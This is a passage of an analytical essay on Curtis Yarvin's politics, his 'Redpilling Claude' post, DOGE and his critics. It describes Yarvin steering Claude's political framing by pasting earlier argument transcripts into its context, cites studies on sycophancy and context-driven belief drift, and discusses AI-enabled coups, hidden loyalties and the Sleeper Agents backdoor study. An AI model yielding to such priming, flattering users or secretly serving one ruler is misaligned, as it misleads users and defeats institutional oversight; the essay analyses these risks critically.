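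There is some evidence for this. After the textile mill in the Austrian village of Marienthal closed around 1930, Marie Jahoda, Paul Lazarsfeld and Hans Zeisel studied how the unemployed spent their time. The villagers had more free time than ever but borrowed about half as many library books. They were also very poor, so it is hard to say how much of their apathy came from having no work. A more recent experiment, which Altman helped to fund, gave 1,000 low-income Americans $1,000 a month for three years. Eva Vivalt and colleagues (2024) reported in "The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income" that recipients worked about 1.3 hours a week less than a comparison group. Money alone did not make them idle, but they lived in an economy that still had jobs, so we cannot tell from the experiment how people would live in an economy without them.

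Yarvin would create the missing demand for labour by banning older machines while keeping AI. He compares the ruler to a video game designer who could give every player a thousand pairs of shoes by copying a file, but makes them craft each pair because a game without effort is boring. Customs officers would treat machine-made shoes from Vietnam like cocaine, and British cobblers would make shoes by hand. AI would still produce the wealth that let people pay $200 for a shirt. Yarvin calls this guild socialism and credits William Morris, the Victorian designer who wanted to bring back craft production. He admits that it is not libertarian at all. In 2007 he had expected a well-run state to leave people free to trade and to take drugs.

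Yarvin is probably right that a voluntary market for handmade goods would be too small, because most people will buy the cheap bag if it looks the same. The shirt is a harder case than he thinks. Eve Fisher (2013), in "The $3,500 Shirt", estimated that a shirt made entirely by hand takes about 479 hours: 7 to sew it, 72 to weave the cloth and 400 to spin the thread. At $200 a shirt, that comes to 42 cents an hour. If machines make the cloth and people only sew, the pay is a respectable $28 an hour before materials, but each shirt provides only seven hours of work. The government would have to decide, trade by trade, how much drudgery is good for people. Residents also couldn't opt out the way a player can quit a game when the grinding gets tedious, and those who wanted cheap shoes would have to smuggle them.

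It is unclear how much of this Yarvin would defend. In the same few minutes he suggested that men need war to live, and that forbidding explosives, chemicals and electricity would make it tolerable.

### "Redpilling Claude"

On 13 January 2026, Yarvin published "Redpilling Claude" in *Gray Mirror*. To "redpill" someone, a slang term his old blog helped to spread, is to convince them that respectable political opinion is false. Yarvin holds that Claude leans left by default and that a user can argue it out of this.

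Yarvin's method relies on the context window, the text a language model can take into account when it writes its next reply. He put an earlier conversation there, in which he had already argued with Claude at length, so the new session continued from the end of that argument. Claude answers questions about American politics in conventional terms by default, but with the earlier conversation in its context window, its replies adopted Yarvin's terms and agreed with much of his account.

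*In Defense of Mencius Moldbug* (2026), a mock courtroom speech on a personal blog, argues that Yarvin's alleged crime is impossible because whatever he persuaded Claude of disappears when he closes the chat window. It is right that the model's stored parameters do not change when someone talks to it. But the conversation is text, and Yarvin or anyone else can paste it into the next chat and get much the same result. This is not much like changing a person's mind, because the user can repeat the conversion whenever he likes and it never happens unless he does.

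Claude's concessions are also weak evidence of who is right. A language model continues the text it is given, so after many pages in which "Claude" concedes one point after another, another concession is the natural continuation. Jiayi Geng and colleagues (2025) measured this effect in "Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models". After ten rounds of discussion, GPT-5 changed 54.7% of its stated beliefs on questions about moral dilemmas and safety. Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, changed 27.2% of its stated political beliefs after just reading texts that argued for the other side. Models also tend to flatter users. Myra Cheng and colleagues (2025), in "Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence", tested 11 models and found that they endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did.

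To show that Claude agreed with him because his arguments were good, Yarvin would need a patient Marxist to try the same approach and fail. If both succeeded, Claude's agreement would not be evidence for either one's views.

His claim about the starting point is better supported, though a single transcript could not establish it. Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall (2025), in "Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models Through User Evaluations", showed about 10,000 Americans the answers of 24 models to 30 political questions. The respondents, including many Democrats, judged nearly all of the models to be left of centre. They saw less slant when the researchers had told a model to be neutral. An answer can seem slanted and still be accurate, since on some questions the accurate answer will please one party more than the other. Still, the slant Yarvin described is probably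 at least partly real.

Anthropic's own figures, published in "Measuring political bias in Claude" (November 2025), are very different. The company wrote 1,350 pairs of requests for the same help, one from a left-wing perspective and one from a right-wing perspective, and used Claude to grade whether the two replies were equally thorough and willing. Claude Opus 4.1 was even-handed in 95% of pairs and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 94%, compared with 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Meta's Llama 4.

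Both findings can be true. Anthropic tested whether Claude will write as good an essay for a conservative as for a progressive. Yarvin objects to the assumptions and vocabulary Claude brings to a question when nobody has asked it to take a side, and a model could pass Anthropic's test and still bring many of them. Anthropic also tested only single replies, so its figures don't show how Claude responds after forty pages of text from Yarvin.

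The episode creates a problem for his earlier view that an AI is the natural slave of whoever can switch it off. Yarvin does not own Claude and cannot switch it off, yet he got it to talk like him by giving it text to read. An AI that worked for a government would read messages from everybody, including the government's enemies, who might influence it in the same way.

### A state that needs fewer people

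Yarvin would nevertheless like to see one working for a government soon. In the interview he described what Rupert Lowe, a British member of Parliament, could do with a parliamentary majority. Lowe's party, Restore Britain, is to the right of Nigel Farage's Reform UK. Yarvin's model was DOGE, the team that Musk led in 2025 to cut the American federal government. Yarvin thinks its young staff discovered that whoever takes over an agency's computers has taken over the agency, and he noted that they did so without much help from AI.

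Yarvin's plan has three steps. The new government identifies the services that people directly rely on, such as import licences, and keeps the 5 to 10% of staff who provide them. It dismisses everyone else at once. Then it copies the servers, including every file and email, and gives the copies to a new, much smaller team, which uses AI to learn how the organisation worked and to run it. The Singju Post also quotes him as saying that Parliament should be "a rubber stamp".

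Yarvin cites Musk's purchase of Twitter, now X, as evidence that this would work. He says the number of engineers there fell from about 3,000 to about 30. Musk gave the BBC a less dramatic figure in 2023, saying the whole staff had gone from just under 8,000 to about 1,500. The company survived, but a website can break for an afternoon without doing much harm. The American government found the first step of the plan difficult. In February 2025 it dismissed hundreds of people from the agency that looks after its nuclear weapons, and within days it was trying to get most of them back. AI could help by reading the files faster than any minister, but the files leave out much of what officials know.

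Yarvin presents three premises as advantages: an AI obeys its owner, weapons can be made to fire only with the right code, and a state can run on a small fraction of its present staff. "AI-Enabled Coups", by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar (2025), concludes from similar premises that sufficiently capable AI could let a very small group, or even one person, carry out a coup in an established democracy. Yarvin does not draw this conclusion in the interview. Anyone who wants to seize power, or to keep it illegally, has always needed the cooperation of many other people, any of whom might refuse. With such AI, a head of state could replace soldiers and officials with systems that are loyal only to him.

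Yarvin's favourite example is the collapse of the Soviet bloc, when its fearsome security services did nothing. In his telling, an officer of the Stasi, the East German secret police, found that his key card no longer worked and went home to wait for his pension. Yarvin infers that a determined new ruler has little to fear from the old regime's employees. But the old rulers had been counting on those same employees. In August 1991, hardliners in Moscow tried to stop the Soviet Union from falling apart. The KGB's Alpha Group refused to storm the Russian parliament as planned, and the coup failed within three days. Machines that obeyed whoever held the codes would have stormed the building, so replacing security forces with them would remove this check on rulers.

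Yarvin could reply that in his design the shareholders hold the master keys. AI might make the old scheme of weapon locks more practical. An autonomous weapon could verify that an order to fire had come through the proper chain of command, and it would not have a soldier's fatigue, fear or ambition.

But the shareholders would have to be sure that the weapons obeyed them. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar warn about secret loyalties, in which the people who build an AI train it to serve one person while it appears to serve the institution. Evan Hubinger and colleagues (2024) produced a simple version in "Sleeper Agents". They trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security holes when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behavior, and in some cases it taught the model to hide it better. In Yarvin's state, the engineers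 who build the army work for the chief executive, so the weapons could pass all of the shareholders' tests and still obey the chief executive over the shareholders in a conflict.

AI developers could instead build systems that sometimes refuse orders. Nine days after "Redpilling Claude", Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude, which sets out how the company wants the model to behave. In it, Anthropic notes that seizing power has historically required many people's cooperation, and asks Claude to refuse to help, even if the request comes from Anthropic. Such an AI would not fit the idea of a natural slave well. It would also be acting on a judgement about which rulers are legitimate, and if a user can persuade it to accept neoreaction, a military officer may be able to persuade it to support a coup. In addition to refusal, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want outside experts to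 audit AI systems for hidden loyalties, several parties to have access to the best models, and governments to buy from more than one supplier. These measures all let one institution check another, but there is no authority above Yarvin's sovereign that could require them.

Residents would lose their economic value to the owner as well as the protection of a reluctant army. A commenter on *Varieties of Doom*, an essay on LessWrong, suggested that respect for ordinary people grew because armies and economies came to need them, and that full automation reverses those incentives. Yarvin made the same assumption in 2013 when he argued that the owner of a country looks after its people because they are its most valuable asset. If AI earns the revenue, they become an expense, and the profit motive that was supposed to protect them gives the owner a reason to let them go. Yarvin sees this danger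 and proposes hand-made shoes to keep people in work, but a board that judged its chief executive by profit would have good reason to dismiss one who closed shoe factories to employ cobblers.

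## Readers, political influence and critics, 2021 to 2026

*Gray Mirror* has a large audience for a newsletter of long political essays. In 2025, The Bulwark's *Curtis Yarvin's Cranky Yearnings* put the combined subscribers of Yarvin's two Substacks at nearly 61,000, including free subscribers. Wikipedia's article *Curtis Yarvin* ranks *Gray Mirror* third among Substack's "history" titles in June 2025.

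Yarvin told the New York Times that his ideas spread mostly through political staffers who "swim in this very online soup". Journalists more often mention Peter Thiel, Vice President JD Vance, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen and Elon Musk. All four have had some contact with him, but it is much harder to show that he changed anything they did.

### Thiel, Vance, Andreessen and Musk

Thiel has known Yarvin the longest. In emails that BuzzFeed News published in 2017, Yarvin said he had watched the 2016 election at Thiel's house and described Thiel as "fully enlightened". Thiel had written in 2009 that he no longer believed freedom and democracy were compatible, which is close to Yarvin's view, though other libertarians had said similar things before either man. But when Barton Gellman asked him about Yarvin's ideas for a 2023 profile in The Atlantic, Thiel said he did not think they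 would work and expected the result to look like Xi's China or Putin's Russia. Thiel's investment in Yarvin's company is well documented, but he was backing its software, and there is no public evidence that Yarvin's politics decided where any of Thiel's other money went.

Vance is the only one of the four to have cited Yarvin while running for office. On the podcast *Jack Murphy Live* in September 2021, he mentioned Yarvin and then said Trump should fire every midlevel bureaucrat, replace them with "our people" and defy the courts if they objected. The Nation's *The Reactionary Prophet of Silicon Valley* reported in 2022 that both Vance and Blake Masters, another Senate candidate funded by Thiel, had spoken favourably of Yarvin's plan to dismiss the civil service. Vance found Yarvin "too pessimistic", according to The Independent's *Commentator who reportedly influenced JD Vance's politics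 calls Trump admin a 'failure'*. Yarvin wrote in July 2024 that he had "barely even met" Vance, whom he called a "random normie politician".

Vance did cite Yarvin, but James Sherk, a labour specialist on the White House staff, developed the policy that most resembles Vance's advice. That policy, an order known as Schedule F, would have made it easy to fire tens of thousands of civil servants. Trump signed it in October 2020, eleven months before the podcast. Biden revoked it, and Trump brought it back on his first day in office in 2025.

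Andreessen has called Yarvin a good friend, and Andreessen's firm invested in Tlon in 2013. His "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" (2023), which people often cite as a sign of neoreactionary influence, names the neoreactionary Nick Land but not Yarvin. Andreessen lists Land among the "patron saints" of techno-optimism and credits him with the idea of a "techno-capital machine", but reverses Land's conclusion by insisting that the machine works for humans. The manifesto is therefore weak evidence of Land's influence and no evidence about *Gray Mirror*.

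Musk had not met Yarvin as of January 2025, according to The Bulwark. In July 2025 the New York Times reported that the two had talked about Musk's plan for a third party. In *The unbearable emptiness of Curtis Yarvin*, Beauchamp (2026) links to that story when he names Musk among the people Yarvin has influenced. The story shows that Musk wanted Yarvin's advice, but by August the Wall Street Journal was reporting that Musk had put the party on hold.

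### Retiring the civil service

The best case for Yarvin's influence on government is DOGE, the Department of Government Efficiency. Yarvin had long urged the government to "retire all government employees", which he shortened to RAGE. In 2008 he guessed that nine in ten civil servants would accept retirement on full pay if offered it the next day. A *Gray Mirror* essay of early 2021 imagined a revolution under the "master of not one but two groundbreaking companies", whose young staff knew nothing about government but went ahead anyway. In 2022, as The Nerd Reich's *Curtis Yarvin Fears His Authoritarian Fantasy Is Flopping* (2025) points out, he described a second Trump term in which a chief executive would run the government on Trump's behalf.

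The likeness to DOGE is striking. A senior DOGE adviser told the Washington Post that Yarvin had given the "most crisp articulation" of the project and that everyone in a policymaking role had read him, even if they could not admit it. This is direct testimony that his writing mattered to the people doing the work, but it comes from one unnamed person, who did not connect his writing to the closing of any particular agency.

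In January 2025 the government emailed its employees an offer to resign and be paid until the end of September, under the subject line "Fork in the Road". Musk had set a precedent in 2022, when he used almost the same words to tell Twitter's staff to work much harder or leave. About 154,000 federal workers, or some 6% of the civilian workforce, eventually took the government's offer. Most of the civil service stayed in place, but this does not test Yarvin's guess because the offer was much less generous than retirement on full pay.

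Yarvin also had a different aim from DOGE, which promised savings. He wanted to empty the agencies to end the existing regime, whether or not that saved money. In his view, DOGE's promise led it to cut research grants and alienate scientists, whom he regards as a kind of nobility that a new king should win over. He compared its staff to chimpanzees trying to play Wagner, and answered "I wish" when a fan told him that Musk was fulfilling the neoreactionary dream.

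### Any effect on AI?

There is no documented case of Yarvin's writing changing an AI law, a government's AI policy or a decision at an AI company. The Bulwark argues only that his hostility to regulation suits an industry that wants little of it. It mentions a 2025 proposal to stop American states from regulating AI, which the Senate removed from Trump's budget bill by 99 votes to 1, but does not say Yarvin was involved.

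In Paris in February 2025, Vance told an international summit that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future, a remark Yarvin might have made. But in May 2025 he told the columnist Ross Douthat that he had read "AI 2027" and that the subject worried him. "AI 2027", the only work on AI risk Vance is known to have read, presents a scenario in which AI systems escape human control and may kill everyone, the opposite of Yarvin's conclusion. Scott Alexander, an old critic of Yarvin, co-wrote it.

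Andreessen also dismisses the danger of extinction, but for a different reason. In "Why AI Will Save the World" (2023), he argued that a machine has no wish to kill anyone because it did not evolve in a struggle to survive. Yarvin's argument was about how much power intelligence brings and who can switch the machine off. Thiel backed DeepMind and pledged money to OpenAI years before Yarvin wrote about AI. Nothing suggests that "Redpilling Claude" changed how Anthropic trains its models.

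### From the "vibes coup" to the last election

Yarvin began to lose hope in the second Trump administration before it took office. Two days after the 2024 election he told readers to enjoy their excitement while they could, because it would never be greater. He dismissed what followed as a "vibes coup", Kofman reports in her New Yorker profile, *Curtis Yarvin's Plot Against America* (2025). In March 2025 he gave the administration a C-minus. He approved of the idea of the Oval Office running the government from the top down, but thought that power shrinks unless its holder keeps using it. He generally supported tariffs but not the way the administration was using them. He wrote of Trump's instincts that "a reflex is not a plan", as quoted in emptywheel's *Yarvin On Trump And His Henchmen* (2025).

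By October he was frightened enough to write that he had to think realistically about how to flee the country, since the Democrats would take revenge. He wrote that the second Trump revolution was failing "because it deserves to fail." The Nerd Reich's *Panicked Curtis Yarvin—JD Vance guru—Plans to Flee USA* reports that he later deleted the sentence about fleeing. In the same post he claimed that abolishing the whole legal system would be easier than removing a single liberal judge. He seems to reason that removing one judge leaves all the system's other defenders in place to resist, whereas abolishing the system would leave nobody to do so.

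He developed this in "The Situation and the Solution", published on 27 December 2025. Sellers's *In a New Post, Curtis Yarvin Thinks Trump Has Failed* explains that the post judges any political act by whether it makes every later act easier. Lower immigration and spending cuts fail this test because the next government can reverse them. A new ruler briefly has "Rubicon energy", named after the river that Caesar crossed to start a civil war, after taking office and loses it by settling down to govern. Yarvin thought Trump had lost his because Trump, like his voters, was afraid of absolute power.

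Yarvin's solution was a "hard party", whose members would obey its leaders instead of debating with them. The party would be a phone app that measured its strength in daily active users and coordinated their votes like moves in a game. Mediaite's *Philosopher Who Influenced JD Vance Calls the Trump Administration a 'Tragedy'* quotes his prediction that the Democrats would wipe out the Republicans in the midterms and then "prosecute everyone, for anything".

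In August 2026 he set out the theory behind this in a long essay, "A real path to grand politics". He defines petty politics as the politics of regular procedure and habitual obedience, and argues that it always gets stuck eventually, while the state heads for disaster. In grand politics anything can change, and he wants it to end in a monarchy. A month later Carter (2026), a hostile writer, agreed in *Curtis Yarvin Was Right About Everything* that Trump's people had neither the knowledge nor the will to finish off American democracy, and was glad of it.

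The Republicans lost the midterms on 3 November 2026, and Yarvin published his explanation within hours. *The midterm postmortem* (Yarvin, 2026) argues that Republicans lose because they think voters care about issues. He describes the United States as "a Third World democracy in which parties are armies", and says that fear and loathing motivate these armies but they need organisation to win. In his view the Democrats have an organisation, while every Republican politician works alone, raising his own money and making his own deals with lobbyists.

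Yarvin expects a Democratic victory in 2028 to produce a permanent one-party state, so he thinks the Republicans have "only one remaining election". He advises Trump to resign at once and let Vance run as the incumbent. In his view, Vance should admit that he does not control the executive branch, which in practice answers to Congress, and stop pretending to govern. Everything Vance does, including foreign policy, should aim to win the next election. After that he would need either a Congress that passes whatever the White House writes, as Yarvin believes Franklin Roosevelt's did, or a new reading of the Constitution that frees the executive from Congress and the courts.

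His forecast of defeat came true, but it was an easy one. The president's party has gained House seats in only three midterms since the start of 1934, those of 1934, 1998 and 2002. The warning about 2028 is bolder, but Yarvin undermines it by writing in the same essay that, judging by the difference elections have made, the country has been a one-party state since 1933. If so, it is hard to see what the Republicans still have to lose in 2028.

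### Did he sell out?

Scott Alexander complains that the younger Yarvin would have been horrified by all this. In the posts that Astral Codex Ten quotes, Yarvin, writing as Moldbug, called right-wing populism "reaction, but laced with cancerous tumors of democracy", and gave Hitler as the example of where it leads. He wrote that a drop of sewage in a barrel of wine makes sewage, and told his followers to stay out of "new political parties, old political parties". He expected a dictatorship without the safeguards of his original design to turn into rule by gangsters. Alexander says Yarvin now lends the glamour of that design to a politician who has adopted none of it.

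Yarvin's admirers reply that his design includes a board that can remove a bad ruler. Alexander answers that nobody is building the board. A better defence of Yarvin is that he never took Trump for the monarch he wanted. He has said that an American monarch must be president of all Americans, and that the new regime must first deliver peace in every civil war, including the cultural ones.

That defence was stronger in 2025 than it is now. Moldbug told his readers not to build a disciplined party that runs on loathing and exists to destroy its rival, and such a party also comes close to what Yarvin has called fascism. He could argue that the emergency leaves no other way, but populists usually make the same argument.

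### Permission and computation

The Bulwark traces most of Yarvin's ideas to older writers. The former Marxist James Burnham had treated political ideals as cover for the rule of elites, and the libertarian Hans-Hermann Hoppe had argued that kings plan further ahead than elected politicians. The Bulwark argues that Yarvin's ideas matter less than the "permission structure" he added, which gave investors and founders a respectable-sounding reason to distrust experts, cut the government and tolerate an autocratic president.

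This is plausible but hard to prove, because most of these people had other reasons. Andreessen, who funds start-ups, gave a reason that would be enough without any theory of monarchy. He told the journalist Bari Weiss in December 2024 that Biden's officials had said to him that the government would let only two or three large companies build advanced AI and that there was no point in funding start-ups.

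The sociologist James Rosenberg does see Yarvin's computational picture of society as new. In *A theorist of American authoritarianism*, Rosenberg (2026) notes that a political "reboot" appeals to both Trump's movement and the leaders of big technology companies. He also asks whether Yarvin's mixture of elitist, pseudo-religious and computational thought reflects chaos more than the order Yarvin wants.

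The suspicion of the reboot metaphor is justified. Rebooting a computer is safe because its programs are stored on a disk that survives the restart, whereas RAGE would remove the people who know how the government works. Yarvin replies that regimes have fallen and been replaced before, as East Germany's was in 1990. But West Germany sent tens of thousands of its own officials to run the new administration. In Iraq in 2003, the American occupiers dissolved the army and dismissed senior members of the ruling party without replacements ready, and an insurgency followed.

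### Assertions and evidence

Zack Beauchamp, a journalist who writes about democracy, thinks even this much engagement is too generous. He calls Yarvin's work "political theory as vaporware", after software that a company advertises but never delivers. Beauchamp objects to the claim that parties are armies because every democratic election is a contest for power, and Yarvin never explains what makes American elections more like war than Swedish ones. He adds that Yarvin offers no evidence that radicals have captured the Democratic Party, whose House members had just chosen the moderate Hakeem Jeffries as their candidate for Speaker by 251 votes to 11.

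Beauchamp is right about the evidence but a little unfair about the meaning. Yarvin does say what he means, which is that Democrats obey and Republicans do not. His claim that voting discipline among Democrats in Congress is "absolute" is definite, but it is false. In November 2025 eight senators from the Democratic side broke with their leader and voted with the Republicans to end a government shutdown. Beauchamp also finds Yarvin's description of voting as "an augmented-reality game" senseless, but anyone who had read about the party app the previous December would recognise the idea.

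Douglas Wilson, an Idaho pastor who defends Yarvin, advises anyone who finds an outrageous Yarvin quotation to read for five minutes on either side of it. In *Book of the Month/March 2026* he calls Yarvin sensible and says he wants a monarch with less power than Roosevelt had. Reading the surrounding text helps with the jokes but not with the midterm essay, where the nearby paragraphs mostly contain more assertions.

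Some of the harshest criticism comes from the right. The activist Christopher Rufo wrote in September 2025 that nobody in authority, "even a small-town mayor or a dogcatcher", had ever publicly adopted Yarvin's ideas and put them into action. The DOGE adviser's remark suggests that some officials may have done so privately. Yarvin has a low opinion of such critics, and in *The frivolity of the pundit right* he writes that neither a pundit nor his readers can ever be sure whether the pundit is speaking the truth. That may be a fair description of punditry, but it does not answer Rufo, who had asked for results.

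### The debate with Glen Weyl

On 4 September 2025 Yarvin debated the economist Glen Weyl at a New York music venue on the question "Should the U.S. Be Ruled by a CEO Dictator?" Weyl, who works at Microsoft, wants technology to help more people take part in government, a task Yarvin wants to relieve them of. Weyl had argued for years against rule by clever designers. In "Why I Am Not a Technocrat" (2019), he wrote that experts who design a system without answering to the people in it miss things that only those people know. *Plurality* (2024), which he wrote with Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, describes online tools that Taiwan has used to find agreement between opposed groups.

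Yarvin also thinks rulers are badly informed, but he blames the Cathedral. The Bulwark replies that the problem is worse in a dictatorship, where few people dare to tell the ruler what he does not want to hear. A monarch who dismissed the professors would still get his information from people who hoped to keep their jobs.

Yarvin's main positive argument is that America has already had such rulers. In his January 2025 interview with the New York Times, part of which Astral Codex Ten reprints, he said that Washington, Lincoln and Roosevelt were "basically national C.E.O.s". He added that democracy is less bad than "very weak", citing the continuation of mass immigration despite opposition from strong majorities.

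All three presidents had to work with a Congress they could not dismiss. When Roosevelt tried to add justices to the Supreme Court in 1937, his party held more than three-quarters of the Senate, but the Senate sent the bill back to committee by 70 votes to 20. Later events have also weakened the immigration example. Americans elected a president who had promised to reduce immigration, and in the year to September 2025 the Border Patrol made fewer arrests at the Mexican border than in any year since 1970.
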